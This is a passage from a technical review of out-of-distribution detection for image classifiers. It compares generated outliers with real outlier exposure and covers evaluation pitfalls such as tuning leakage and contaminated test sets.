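The formulas for a perfect classifier suggest that the weight $\beta$ should hardly matter. Doubling it doubles the odds of the reject class for every input, so the threshold has to move but the ranking of inputs stays the same. Under the confidence loss, the top probability for a clear label at equal densities is 0.70 with $\beta=0.5$, 0.55 with $\beta=1$ and 0.40 with $\beta=2$. The ranking of clearly labelled images doesn't change. The penalty also adds the same amount to every known class, so the most probable one stays the same.

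Real networks have limited capacity and training data, so a heavier penalty can make them fit the known classes less well. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a penalty weight that had a negligible effect on accuracy. To avoid using the test datasets for this choice, they made separate validation outliers by averaging two known images, shuffling sixteen patches of an image, inverting its colours or distorting it in similar ways. The same approach suits generated outliers, provided that the validation outliers are made by a different procedure from those in training.

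If some classes are much more common than others, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the class frequencies as the target for the confidence penalty instead of equal probabilities, though equal probabilities worked well enough for their datasets. With 90% healthy scans and 10% diseased ones, the ideal prediction for an outlier would be 0.9 for "healthy". That would count as fairly confident under MSP, so the developer would need a score that compares predictions with the class frequencies.

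Even with the usual target, MSP misses part of the penalty's effect, because training pushes every class probability towards $1/K$ and MSP uses only the largest. Hendrycks and colleagues also scored inputs by the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction, which uses all the probabilities and is lower for less familiar inputs. The table gives the percentage of in-distribution images that each score wrongly flagged when it flagged 95% of OOD images.

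| Known data | Classes | MSP | Cross-entropy from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 38.5 | 33.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 14.0 | 7.5 |
| Places365 | 365 | 28.2 | 19.6 |

The change requires no new training, and it helped most on the datasets with many classes.

### When to introduce the outliers

A developer can train a classifier with outliers from the start or use them to fine-tune one already trained on its classes. Hendrycks and colleagues compared both approaches on CIFAR-10 with real outliers. The false alarm rate is again the percentage of in-distribution images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

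| Training | Classification errors (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 5.16 | 34.94 |
| Outliers in fine-tuning | 5.27 | 9.50 |
| Outliers from the start | 4.26 | 6.15 |

Training from the start did better on both measures, and they report that it usually does. They still fine-tuned in most experiments because it takes less time and sometimes less memory. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning took 10 passes over the training data, compared with 100 for the original training.

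Wang and colleagues found the opposite with CMG's outliers, which are generated from mixtures of class labels, possibly because these outliers closely resemble the known classes. They may interfere with learning the classes at first, while varied web images are easier to tell apart from them. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly, so a developer using generated outliers has reason to try both schedules.

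Training on outliers usually has little effect on accuracy if they don't overlap with the known classes. In Lee and colleagues' comparison of targets, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 80.1% with ordinary training, 80.6% with the confidence loss and 79.6% with a reject class. Random variation between training runs could explain differences this small. In Du and colleagues' tests, however, training on GAN images lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by about nine points.

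### Making outliers harder during training

Once the classifier gives an outlier equal class probabilities, the confidence penalty on that outlier no longer changes the network. A fixed set of outliers can therefore stop being useful while the classifier is still overconfident on similar inputs. One remedy is to alter each outlier during training so that the current classifier scores it as more familiar, then apply the penalty to the altered version.

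Hein and colleagues' method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), starts from a smoothed noise image. In 40 small steps, it adjusts the image to make the classifier as confident as possible, keeping every pixel within 0.3 of its starting value on a scale from 0 to 1. It then trains the classifier to be less confident about the result.

Training a CIFAR-10 classifier on unaltered noise reduced its average confidence on new noise images to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. When Hein and colleagues adversarially altered the new images, its confidence rose to 98.5%. With ACET, which trains the classifier on adversarially altered noise, its confidence on altered noise was only 11.2%. But ACET didn't help the classifier recognise unfamiliar objects. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 photographs from CIFAR-10 ones was 85.2% with ACET and 85.6% with ordinary training.

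Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025), start from generated images instead. They use about 10,000 images from BigGAN, a large GAN that they trained only on the known data. To make its output less typical, they draw its random inputs with a variance of 2. Their method, adversarial outlier exposure (AOE), then fine-tunes an existing classifier:

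1. Compute how the energy of a generated image $x$ would change with each pixel value. This is the gradient $\nabla_xE(x)$.
2. Move every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the energy: $\hat{x}=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xE(x))$.
3. Train the classifier to give $\hat{x}$ equal class probabilities, alongside its usual training on real images.

A small step can lower the energy a lot because it changes many pixels at once. If each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values has a gradient of size 0.01, a step that changes each value by 0.1 lowers the energy by about 3, provided the gradient stays roughly constant. The altered images don't look like known objects, but the classifier assigns them energies closer to those of real images.

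The table gives average AUROC in per cent over eight OOD datasets. The third row replaces the directed step with random noise.

| Training | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 86.9 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Generated outliers | 94.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
| Generated outliers with random noise | 94.7 | 96.6 | 84.5 | 91.1 |
| AOE | 95.1 | 96.8 | 86.1 | 93.7 |

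When energy is the score, random noise accounts for most of the improvement over unaltered outliers. AOE's directed step adds only 0.2 points beyond random noise on CIFAR-10, but 2.6 points on CIFAR-100. Two of the eight test sets consist entirely of noise, which probably favours training on noisy outliers. Some detectors that use no outliers also come close to these results. A Mahalanobis detector on an ordinary classifier scored 95.6% on CIFAR-10, and another feature-based detector, ViM, scored 90.1% on CIFAR-100.

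The energy score improved even though the penalty in step 3 acts only on probabilities. Making the logits equal raises the energy if their average stays the same. With ten classes, for example, one logit of 9 and nine of −1 give an energy of about −9.0, while ten logits of 0 give −2.3. But the penalty can't raise the energy of an outlier whose logits are all equal and high, because its probabilities are already uniform. Step 2 could produce such images, since it lowers energy without regard to the probabilities. A loss that separates energies directly would still raise their energy.

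Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100. Most of the gain in detection came in the first three of ten passes over the data. Botschen and colleagues also tried altering the real training images to raise their energy, but this made performance significantly worse. A stronger attack with several steps was consistently less useful for altering the outliers than the single-step attack, and they don't explain why.

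AOE also made the detector harder to fool. When Botschen and colleagues altered the OOD test images to make the classifier confident, detection with AOE stayed well above chance at every strength they tried. Detection after training on unaltered outliers fell below chance on some datasets under the largest changes. The test used a single-step attack much like the one in training, so a stronger attack might still succeed. Hein and colleagues trained ACET with a 40-step attack and tested it with a stronger 200-step one, and it still kept confidence on altered noise low.

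## Testing the detector and diagnosing failures

A developer has to test the finished detector on real unfamiliar inputs that were not used to build it. Several published experiments break this rule, often in ways that are easy to overlook.

### A test procedure

1. Choose the final test sets before training anything, with at least one near-OOD set and one far-OOD set. Set aside another collection of real outliers, of a different kind, for choosing settings.
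2. Look through the test images and remove any that show a known class. If the near-OOD set consists of classes held back from the original dataset, remove those classes from the generator's training data as well as the classifier's.
3. Fix every setting using only known images and the outliers set aside for this purpose. The settings include the penalty weight, the distance of outliers from the data, the stopping point, the resizing method and the detection score.
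4. Train several copies from different random seeds, and retrain the generator each time. Do the same for an ordinary classifier with the same network, and spend as much effort on tuning it.
5. Set one threshold from known validation images and use it for every test set. Report each set separately, with the spread across seeds, and give accuracy on the known classes with and without the outliers.

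Some popular test pairs are too easy to be useful for comparing good detectors. Mukhoti and colleagues noted in 2022 that a Vision Transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches, already had an AUROC above 99.5% with CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data.

Plain black or white images also belong in the test, because a faulty camera can produce them. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) provides 17 sets of simple artificial images and suggests that a detector fails a set if it misses more than 10% of the images. One Mahalanobis detector missed every black image, although detectors of this type often did well on photographs.

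The number of test images limits how precisely anyone can measure a miss rate. If the true rate is $p$, the standard error from $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is at most 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images. GCOS's test on manufactured items appears to use only 65 images, so its standard error can be as high as 6.2 points.

Testing on more images doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If single-run results have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.0. A one-point gain would then be weak evidence of any improvement.

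Small changes in accuracy can mean large relative changes in the error rate. In Vernekar and colleagues' experiment on digits 0 to 4, training with outliers lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 99.5%. They found no significant change, but the error rate had more than doubled, from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### Tuning leakage

Tuning leakage occurs when a developer uses the test outliers to choose settings. Lee and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from each out-of-distribution dataset and used them to choose among 21 penalty weights, two batch sizes and three learning rates. They kept the settings with the lowest detection error on those images and reported "the best test result" for each method.

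A developer preparing a detector for real use wouldn't have samples of the inputs it will fail on. In joint GAN training, the penalty weight also affects what the generator produces, so the test datasets indirectly influenced the generated outliers.

Reporting the best result adds a second bias. The three lists of settings give 126 combinations for joint training, but only six for ordinary training, where the penalty weight is zero. Suppose all the combinations were equally good and their test results varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 126 results would be about 2.6 points too high on average, and the best of six about 1.3. Random variation of this size can't explain the method's largest gains, but it could make joint training look slightly better than ordinary training when it isn't.

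Vernekar and colleagues leaked less information. They chose settings by accuracy on the known classes and by AUROC on one OOD dataset, which was NotMNIST (letters in various typefaces) for digit classifiers and the EMNIST letters for clothing classifiers. They also reported results on both datasets, but they didn't retune for each test set, so a reader can ignore the rows where the tuning and test datasets match.

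Results in the remaining rows may still be inflated if their test images resemble the tuning images. For the classifier trained on all the clothing classes, every test set of recognisable images showed written characters, so tuning on letters could have helped with all of them. The classifier trained on half the clothing classes missed at most 1.8% of images in any set of characters, but 19.7% of the unseen clothing. This difference doesn't measure how much tuning on letters helped, because unseen clothing is harder to detect regardless of tuning. It does show why the tuning outliers should be of a different kind from the test outliers.

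### Why a method without outliers may still need some

A method can train without real outliers but still need them to choose when to stop training. Kong and Ramanan (2021) studied this in *OpenGAN* with a GAN trained only on known data. Their OpenGAN-0 uses the GAN's discriminator directly as the detector, on the assumption that it will rate unfamiliar images as less real.

When a GAN's generator is perfect, the best discriminator outputs one half for every input, so successful training eventually makes the discriminator useless as a detector. Kong and Ramanan found that neither the last saved discriminator nor the one with the lowest training error worked, so they had to pick the one that best separated known images from a validation set of real outliers.

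The validation outliers didn't have to match the test outliers closely. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a version of OpenGAN-0 that works on pixels, with Tiny ImageNet as the known data. Cityscapes is a collection of street photographs.

| Outliers used for selection | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | MNIST | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
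| MNIST | 99.9 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 91.1 |
| Cityscapes | 99.9 | 99.9 | 91.5 | 99.9 |

The selected versions usually worked on other datasets too, but the one chosen with CIFAR-10 barely beat chance on MNIST. A version that operates on a classifier's features was more consistent, with a lowest score of 93.4%. A validation set with several kinds of outlier is therefore safer than one with a single kind.

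Some of OpenGAN-0's other results are less trustworthy. In experiments that split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, Kong and Ramanan used the same validation images to select the discriminator and to report its score. On Cityscapes, where the task was to find pixels belonging to unknown objects, they selected the discriminator on ten images and tested it on 500 others. OpenGAN-0's AUROC there was 70.9%, slightly below MSP's 72.1%.

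A classifier trained on a fixed set of generated outliers doesn't face the same collapse, because no generator is being trained against it. Its developer still has to choose a penalty weight and how far away to place the outliers, and accuracy on known images is little help in choosing either.

Generated images might be useful as validation outliers if they come from a generator that the detector was not trained against. Mukhoti and colleagues found that models that did well on their generated near-OOD images also did well on real benchmarks, and they suggest that testing might not need a real OOD dataset. Kong and Ramanan found generated images insufficient for model selection, but their discriminator had trained against the generator that made those images. Real outliers remain the safer choice for the final test.

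### Outliers crowd into one region

The generated outliers may be crowded together if the detector improves on some kinds of unfamiliar input but not on others that seem no harder, or if adding more outliers from the same generator makes little difference. The published cases of crowding are the toy problems in which Vernekar and colleagues' GAN samples reached only part of the boundary.

For images, a developer can check the outliers in the feature space of an ordinary classifier. The following checks come from geometric reasoning and not from a published test:

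- Assign each outlier to the nearest class mean. If 900 of 1,000 outliers lie nearest to one class out of ten, the other nine have little protection.
- For each class, take the directions from its mean to the outliers assigned to it, as vectors of length 1, and average them. The average has a length near 1 if the outliers are all on one side, and near 0 if they are spread evenly. Two clusters on opposite sides also give 0, so a plot is still worthwhile.

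If the generated outliers are too similar, the developer can start each one from a different training image or penalise outliers that resemble one another. Lee and colleagues' penalty of this kind improved detection with photographs but worsened it with house numbers, so the developer should test the detector again afterwards.

### Outliers belong to a known class

If many outliers are valid members of a known class, the classifier becomes less accurate or less confident on that class. Lee and colleagues noticed that their modified GAN still produced some digit-like images, and experiments by Zheng, Wang and colleagues confirmed that such outliers harm detection.

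The most direct way to check whether generated outliers show known classes is to have a person label a random sample of them without knowing which class each came from. If none of 100 shows a known class, the true proportion of outliers that do is probably below 3%, because a proportion of 3% would produce such a sample only about 5% of the time.

Mukhoti and colleagues filter generated images automatically with several different networks, all trained on the known classes. If network $t$ of $T$ gives class probabilities $p_t$, and $H$ is entropy, the filter computes

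$$\mathrm{MI}(x)=H\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big]-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H[p_t]$$

This estimate of mutual information measures disagreement between the networks. With two networks and two classes, the value is 0 if both networks assign each class a probability of 0.5, because their predictions are the same even though both are uncertain. If one network assigns a probability of 1 to the first class and the other assigns a probability of 1 to the second, the value is ln 2, about 0.69.

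For CIFAR-10, the filter used six networks and kept images with values between 0.2 and 0.6. The lower limit removes images that probably belong to a known class, and the upper limit removes images too unlike the training data. But the filter also discards unfamiliar images that all the networks confidently assign to the same class. These would be especially useful in training, so a person should look at some of the rejected images too.

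### The classifier learns the generator's artefacts

A classifier can reject generated outliers by recognising traces of the generator, such as blur or a repeated texture. The sign of this failure is that the classifier detects new images from the same generator almost perfectly but detects real outliers poorly. The failure resembles the memorisation of noise in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, but the generator's traces may be invisible to a person.

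Over 50 passes through the training data, Kong and Ramanan compared how well the discriminator separated generated images from real ones with how well it separated unknown classes from known ones. The first task was much easier, and success at it didn't predict success at the second. They don't identify the cue the discriminator used. Doorenbos and colleagues do identify one in their resizing experiments, since changing only how they shrank the outliers changed the miss rate by many points.

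To test whether the detector is reacting to artefacts, a developer can use the VAE to encode and decode genuine images of a known class, such as the digit 7. If the detector accepts the originals but rejects reconstructions that are still clearly sevens, it is probably reacting to artefacts from the decoder. A basic GAN has no encoder, so the equivalent check needs generated images that a person has confirmed belong to a known class.

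To give real and generated images the same traces, the developer can resize and compress them identically and add reconstructions of known images to the training data under their correct labels. ATOL takes a related approach, training the classifier to give artificial and real known examples similar representations. None of the published experiments described here tests the reconstruction check.

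### Only far-OOD detection improves

A detector's average score over several test sets can improve while near-OOD detection gets worse, as happened with Vernekar and colleagues' classifier of digits 0 to 4. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images the detector misses when it accepts 95% of known images.

| Test images | Ordinary classifier, MSP | VAE outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 23.0 |
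| Handwritten letters | 25.3 | 3.7 |
| Typeface letters | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| Clothing | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Omniglot characters | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Average | 13.6 | 5.4 |

The average miss rate fell by 60%, but a developer who expects unfamiliar digits would do better with the ordinary classifier.

This problem also affects detectors that don't use generated outliers. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduced a hand-selected test set that avoids unnecessary differences in image style. Many modern detectors responded more to changes in style than to new classes, and the improvements claimed for many of them disappeared on this set.

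Scoring near-OOD and far-OOD inputs separately reveals the failure. To find its cause, the developer can also test known objects in an altered style, such as drawings or blurred photographs of dogs. If the detector flags these more often than sharp photographs of an unknown animal, it is responding mainly to style.

Moving some outliers closer to the known classes may help, but it also risks turning them into valid members of those classes, so the developer should label another sample by hand after the change. If near-OOD detection still doesn't improve, the detector is suitable only for plainly different inputs.

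### Contaminated test sets

All these checks depend on the OOD test images being unfamiliar. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each test set commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the percentage that showed at least one of the thousand known classes, leaving out unclear images.

| Test set | Images showing a known class (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
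| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Some overlaps come from the labels. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet has a "hay" class. Others are accidental, as when a picture of a striped texture shows a zebra.

Contamination raises the measured miss rate, because a detector that correctly accepts a known object gets a penalty for it. If a share $c$ of the test images shows known classes, and the detector accepts a share $a$ of those images and a share $m$ of the truly unfamiliar ones, the measured miss rate is

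$$ca+(1-c)m$$

On Places, a detector that accepted 95% of the known objects and caught every unfamiliar image would still appear to miss about 57%.

Contamination can also make a worse detector score better. Suppose half the images in the "unfamiliar" test set show known objects. A strong detector accepts 95% of these and misses 20% of the truly unfamiliar images, so its measured miss rate is 57.5%. A weak detector accepts only 70% of the known objects and misses 40% of the unfamiliar images, yet its measured miss rate is lower, at 55%.

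Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a flying fox, which isn't an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are one. A Vision Transformer recognised the oranges, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. An older network, ResNet-50, predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which was counted as detecting an unfamiliar image.

Removing the contaminated images from the sample of Species lowered the Vision Transformer's miss rate by 25.6 points with MSP and 33.2 points with a Mahalanobis detector. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore made the Mahalanobis detector look about 7 points worse relative to MSP than it was. These results are for classifiers that cover all thousand ImageNet classes. The ImageNet-100 classifiers in the DREAM-OOD experiments cover a tenth as many, so contamination probably affected their scores on Places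 less.

As a replacement, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image for known objects. They recommend reporting results for each class separately, because an average can hide severe failures. The detector with the lowest average miss rate in their tests still missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts.

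A later audit found the opposite error, unfamiliar images among the supposedly known ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project couldn't assign to any class. They concluded that 655 (1.3% of the validation set) belonged to no ImageNet class, 962 showed a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. If a detector may reject 5% of the "known" images, correctly rejecting all 655 would use up about a quarter of that allowance.

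Rozumnyi and colleagues turned the 655 images into a new OOD test. With the same strong classifier and the best of 21 detection scores for each set, the miss rate was 65.0% on these images and 16.9% on NINCO. The images are unusually hard because people had already mistaken them for known classes, so they are more representative of difficult near-OOD inputs than of typical ones.

Leakage can also happen through the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that labelled a class as OOD but left its images in the data used to fit the detector. The detector learned to treat the class as normal, which inverted its scores. Inspecting the test images for other known objects can't reveal this error. An AUROC far below 50% is a warning sign, especially if an ordinary classifier easily learns to recognise the class.

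Pretraining may cause a subtler version of the problem. *ICONIC-444* (2026) points out that the ImageNet-OOD test images come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that developers often use for pretraining, so a model may already have seen similar images. The concern is reasonable, but Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for this effect in their own tests and found no substantial difference for classes that overlapped with ImageNet-21k.

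Test sets for object detection, in which a network locates every object in an image, have the same contamination problem. *FindMeIfYouCan* found people and dining tables, both known categories, in the OOD images of an existing benchmark. Filtering by label can't remove all such images because the original annotators didn't label every object, so someone has to check the images by hand.

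## How generated outliers compare with outlier exposure

Generated outliers have rarely matched the results that outlier exposure achieved on everyday photographs in 2018. Hendrycks and colleagues took classifiers already trained on their known classes and fine-tuned them on real outliers with the confidence penalty. The table gives averages over several OOD test sets and ten runs. False alarms are the percentage of in-distribution images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD images.

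| Known data | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, outlier exposure | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

The gains on text were just as large. With Wikipedia sentences as outliers and a threshold that caught 90% of OOD text, false alarms fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for a classifier of newsgroup posts, from 43.5% to 0.8% for a classifier of questions, and from 74.9% to 27.3% for a classifier of film reviews.

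### The first direct comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested joint GAN training, using code published by Lee and colleagues. They trained one network normally and another alongside a GAN, then fine-tuned the GAN-trained network on real outliers.

| Known data | Measure | Ordinary | GAN | GAN, then outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | False alarms | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
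| CIFAR-100 | False alarms | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

On CIFAR-10, training with the GAN raised AUROC by 1.5 points but also raised the false alarm rate by 5 points. The false alarm rate is measured when the detector catches 95% of OOD images, which requires flagging some that look very familiar. GAN training apparently made those images harder to separate from in-distribution ones, while improving the ranking elsewhere.

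Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector receives 990 ordinary inputs and 10 unfamiliar ones, with its threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs. The GAN-trained detector would raise about 369 false alarms, compared with 320 for the standard detector and 117 for the one trained with outlier exposure. About one in 40 flagged inputs would be unfamiliar with the GAN, and about one in 13 with outlier exposure, so even the better detector would be tedious to use if unfamiliar inputs were this rare.

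The last network used both a GAN and outlier exposure, so the experiment doesn't compare a GAN with outlier exposure alone. In the main experiments, outlier exposure without a GAN reached an AUROC of 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on CIFAR-100, higher than the two treatments together. But the networks in the main experiments started from better baselines, so the difference doesn't prove that the GAN did harm. There is also no evidence here that adding a GAN to real outliers helps.

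Hendrycks and colleagues kept the default settings of the GAN code and used a single network for all the test sets, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned a network for each one. Using a single network keeps information about the test sets out of the tuning, but the comparison may understate how well joint training works.

The GAN was also an early design (a DCGAN) trained only on the CIFAR training images, while the real outliers came from a collection of 80 million images. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against that GAN with those settings, but much weaker evidence against generated outliers in general.

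### Generative Outlier Exposure

*On Outlier Exposure with Generative Models* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2022) keeps the training procedure of outlier exposure but replaces the real outliers with samples from a generator. The method, Generative Outlier Exposure (GOE), draws samples from low-density regions of the generator's distribution and trains the classifier to be uncertain about them. It does not change how the generator is trained, so a developer can use an existing generator.

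For CIFAR-100, the generator was a BigGAN trained on that dataset. The pytorch-ood library distributes two sets of its samples, and *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.goe* lists their spread parameters as 2 and 50. If the parameter is the variance of the generator's random input, as in later work by the same group, both values are extreme. A random vector of 128 numbers with the usual variance of 1 has a length of about 11.3 and almost never exceeds 14. The typical length is 16 with a variance of 2, and 80 with a variance of 50. Such inputs practically never occur in training, so the generator's outputs for them are extrapolations.

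This procedure doesn't need an estimate of how probable each finished image is, and such estimates can be badly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues fitted PixelCNN++, a model that computes an explicit density, to CIFAR-10 and used low density as a sign of an unfamiliar image. Its AUROC on house numbers was 15.8%, so it usually assigned them a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs. Choosing low-density images as outliers would therefore have tended to miss house numbers. Fine-tuning the model on real outliers raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

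Kirchheim and Ortmeier report that GOE was effective on several image and text datasets, including ImageNet. They describe it as a first step and mainly claim that generated outliers tend to make a classifier more robust to OOD data than uniform noise does. Since noise barely helps as a source of outliers for images, this comparison doesn't show that a generator can replace a real dataset.

The 2025 follow-up by Botschen and colleagues, who include both creators of GOE, can be roughly compared with the work of Hendrycks and colleagues, who used real outliers. The training in the follow-up otherwise closely resembles theirs. One row of the follow-up's results is labelled "Outlier Exposure", but its outliers are BigGAN images, and Botschen and colleagues leave tests with real outliers to future work. The table gives AUROC with MSP as the score.

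| Known data | Outliers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Real | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | BigGAN | 89.4 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Real | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | BigGAN | 79.2 | 81.7 |

Generated outliers achieved a little over half the gain from real ones on CIFAR-10 and about a sixth of it on CIFAR-100. The two teams used different test sets, so these fractions are only a rough guide. Botschen and colleagues' test sets include resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. The OpenOOD benchmark excludes widely used resized sets like these because visible artefacts make them trivial to detect.

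Making the generated outliers stranger or more numerous seems unlikely to close the gap with outlier exposure. Botschen and colleagues found that raising the variance slightly above 1 helped a little, but raising it further, up to 10, made little difference. Adding more outliers improved detection at first, but the benefit soon levelled off.

### Results under one protocol

OpenOOD v1.5 provides the most useful comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, with many methods and ran each one three times. For the CIFAR classifiers, they built a real outlier set from 597 ImageNet classes that appear in none of the test sets. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, they used photographs of the other 800 as outliers. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

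| Training | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Ordinary, energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| VOS | 87.7 | 90.8 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 84.8 | 89.0 |

Real outliers helped a lot with near-OOD images on both CIFAR datasets, but only slightly on ImageNet-200, where they made far-OOD detection worse. VOS, which generates outliers as feature vectors, gained at most 1.5 points over an ordinary classifier scored by energy. It looks more useful for far-OOD images on CIFAR-100 when compared with MSP, but the energy-scored classifier is the fairer baseline because VOS trains the classifier to separate energies.

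NPOS, which finds isolated feature vectors and adds noise to them, had less consistent results. Its near-OOD scores were 89.8% on CIFAR-10, 78.4% on CIFAR-100 and 79.4% on ImageNet-200, the last two below MSP. But on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200 it scored 94.5%, well above outlier exposure. ASH, which modifies the features of an already trained classifier, scored 93.9% on the same images without using any outliers, so even this result is not strong evidence for generating outliers.

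The near-OOD advantage of outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues found that real outliers help mainly when the test images resemble them. The near-OOD score averages results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the Tiny ImageNet images come from the same parent collection as the training outliers, although the classes differ. If outlier exposure scored 99% on Tiny ImageNet, the published average of 88.3% would imply a score of 77.6% on CIFAR-10, which is below the ordinary classifier's average for the two sets. The published average is therefore compatible with a large gain on similar photographs from the same source as the training outliers and no gain on other images.

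*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors tend to overfit the differences in style between the outlier dataset and the known images. Generated outliers have the same problem, because a generator leaves its own traces in the images it produces.

Two later comparisons are more favourable to generated outliers. In the first, Du and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers in the same way with either 100,000 images generated by DREAM-OOD or 300,000 real outliers. When the detector accepted 95% of known images, it missed 40.3% of OOD images with generated outliers and 54.3% with real ones. However, real outliers gave a slightly higher AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds (91.3% against 90.2%).

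The 14-point difference in missed images might have little to do with what the pictures show, since Doorenbos and colleagues changed DREAM-OOD's miss rate by 15 points just by resizing its images differently.

The second comparison is by the developers of BootOOD, which mixes the features of different known classes to make outliers. Wang and colleagues followed the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol and reported these AUROC values for CIFAR-10:

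| Training | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Known-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BootOOD | 92.4 | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.1 | 95.7 | 94.2 |

Outlier exposure, which uses real outliers, beat BootOOD by less than two points on near-OOD images but did not beat it on far-OOD ones. The near-OOD difference was larger at a strict threshold, where FPR95 was 31.3% for BootOOD and 19.7% for outlier exposure.

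Wang and colleagues also claim that BootOOD beats outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, with a near-OOD score of 83.1%. Zhang and colleagues measured 88.3% for outlier exposure on the same benchmark, with a spread of only 0.1 between runs. Wang and colleagues must therefore have obtained a score for outlier exposure at least five points lower, and their paper doesn't explain the difference.

The BootOOD results also show signs of copying errors. The NPOS figures for ImageNet-200 and CIFAR-100 are identical on all four detection measures, including the spreads, although the two experiments use different images and classes. BootOOD's CIFAR-10 result is plausible, but its claimed win on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence until someone else reproduces it.

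### What pretraining contributes

Training on outliers is only one way to improve a detector. Zhang and colleagues compared three ImageNet classifiers with the same Vision Transformer architecture and trained none of them on outliers. The first learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. The second was CLIP, which classifies without further training. The third was DINOv2, a network that learned from a large number of unlabelled images, with a simple output layer added. DINOv2 was clearly better than the ImageNet-trained network in every OOD test. CLIP was much better than the ImageNet-trained network on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

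The wider pretraining of CLIP and DINOv2 is a more likely source of the gain than architecture alone. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, transformers detected OOD images no better than a ResNet-50, even though they classified known images about five points more accurately. However, the best detection score also varies between architectures.

In 2022, Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP's representations to detect anomalies without training on any images from the task, and reported state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A developer who builds a classifier on CLIP and also trains it with generated outliers could easily credit the outliers with an improvement that came from CLIP.

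The same confusion arises when the pretrained network is the generator, as in DREAM-OOD. A fair experiment would use the same classifier and pretraining throughout and compare three sources of outliers: a generator fitted to the known data, a generator trained on web data, and real images from the web. None of the comparisons above includes all three.

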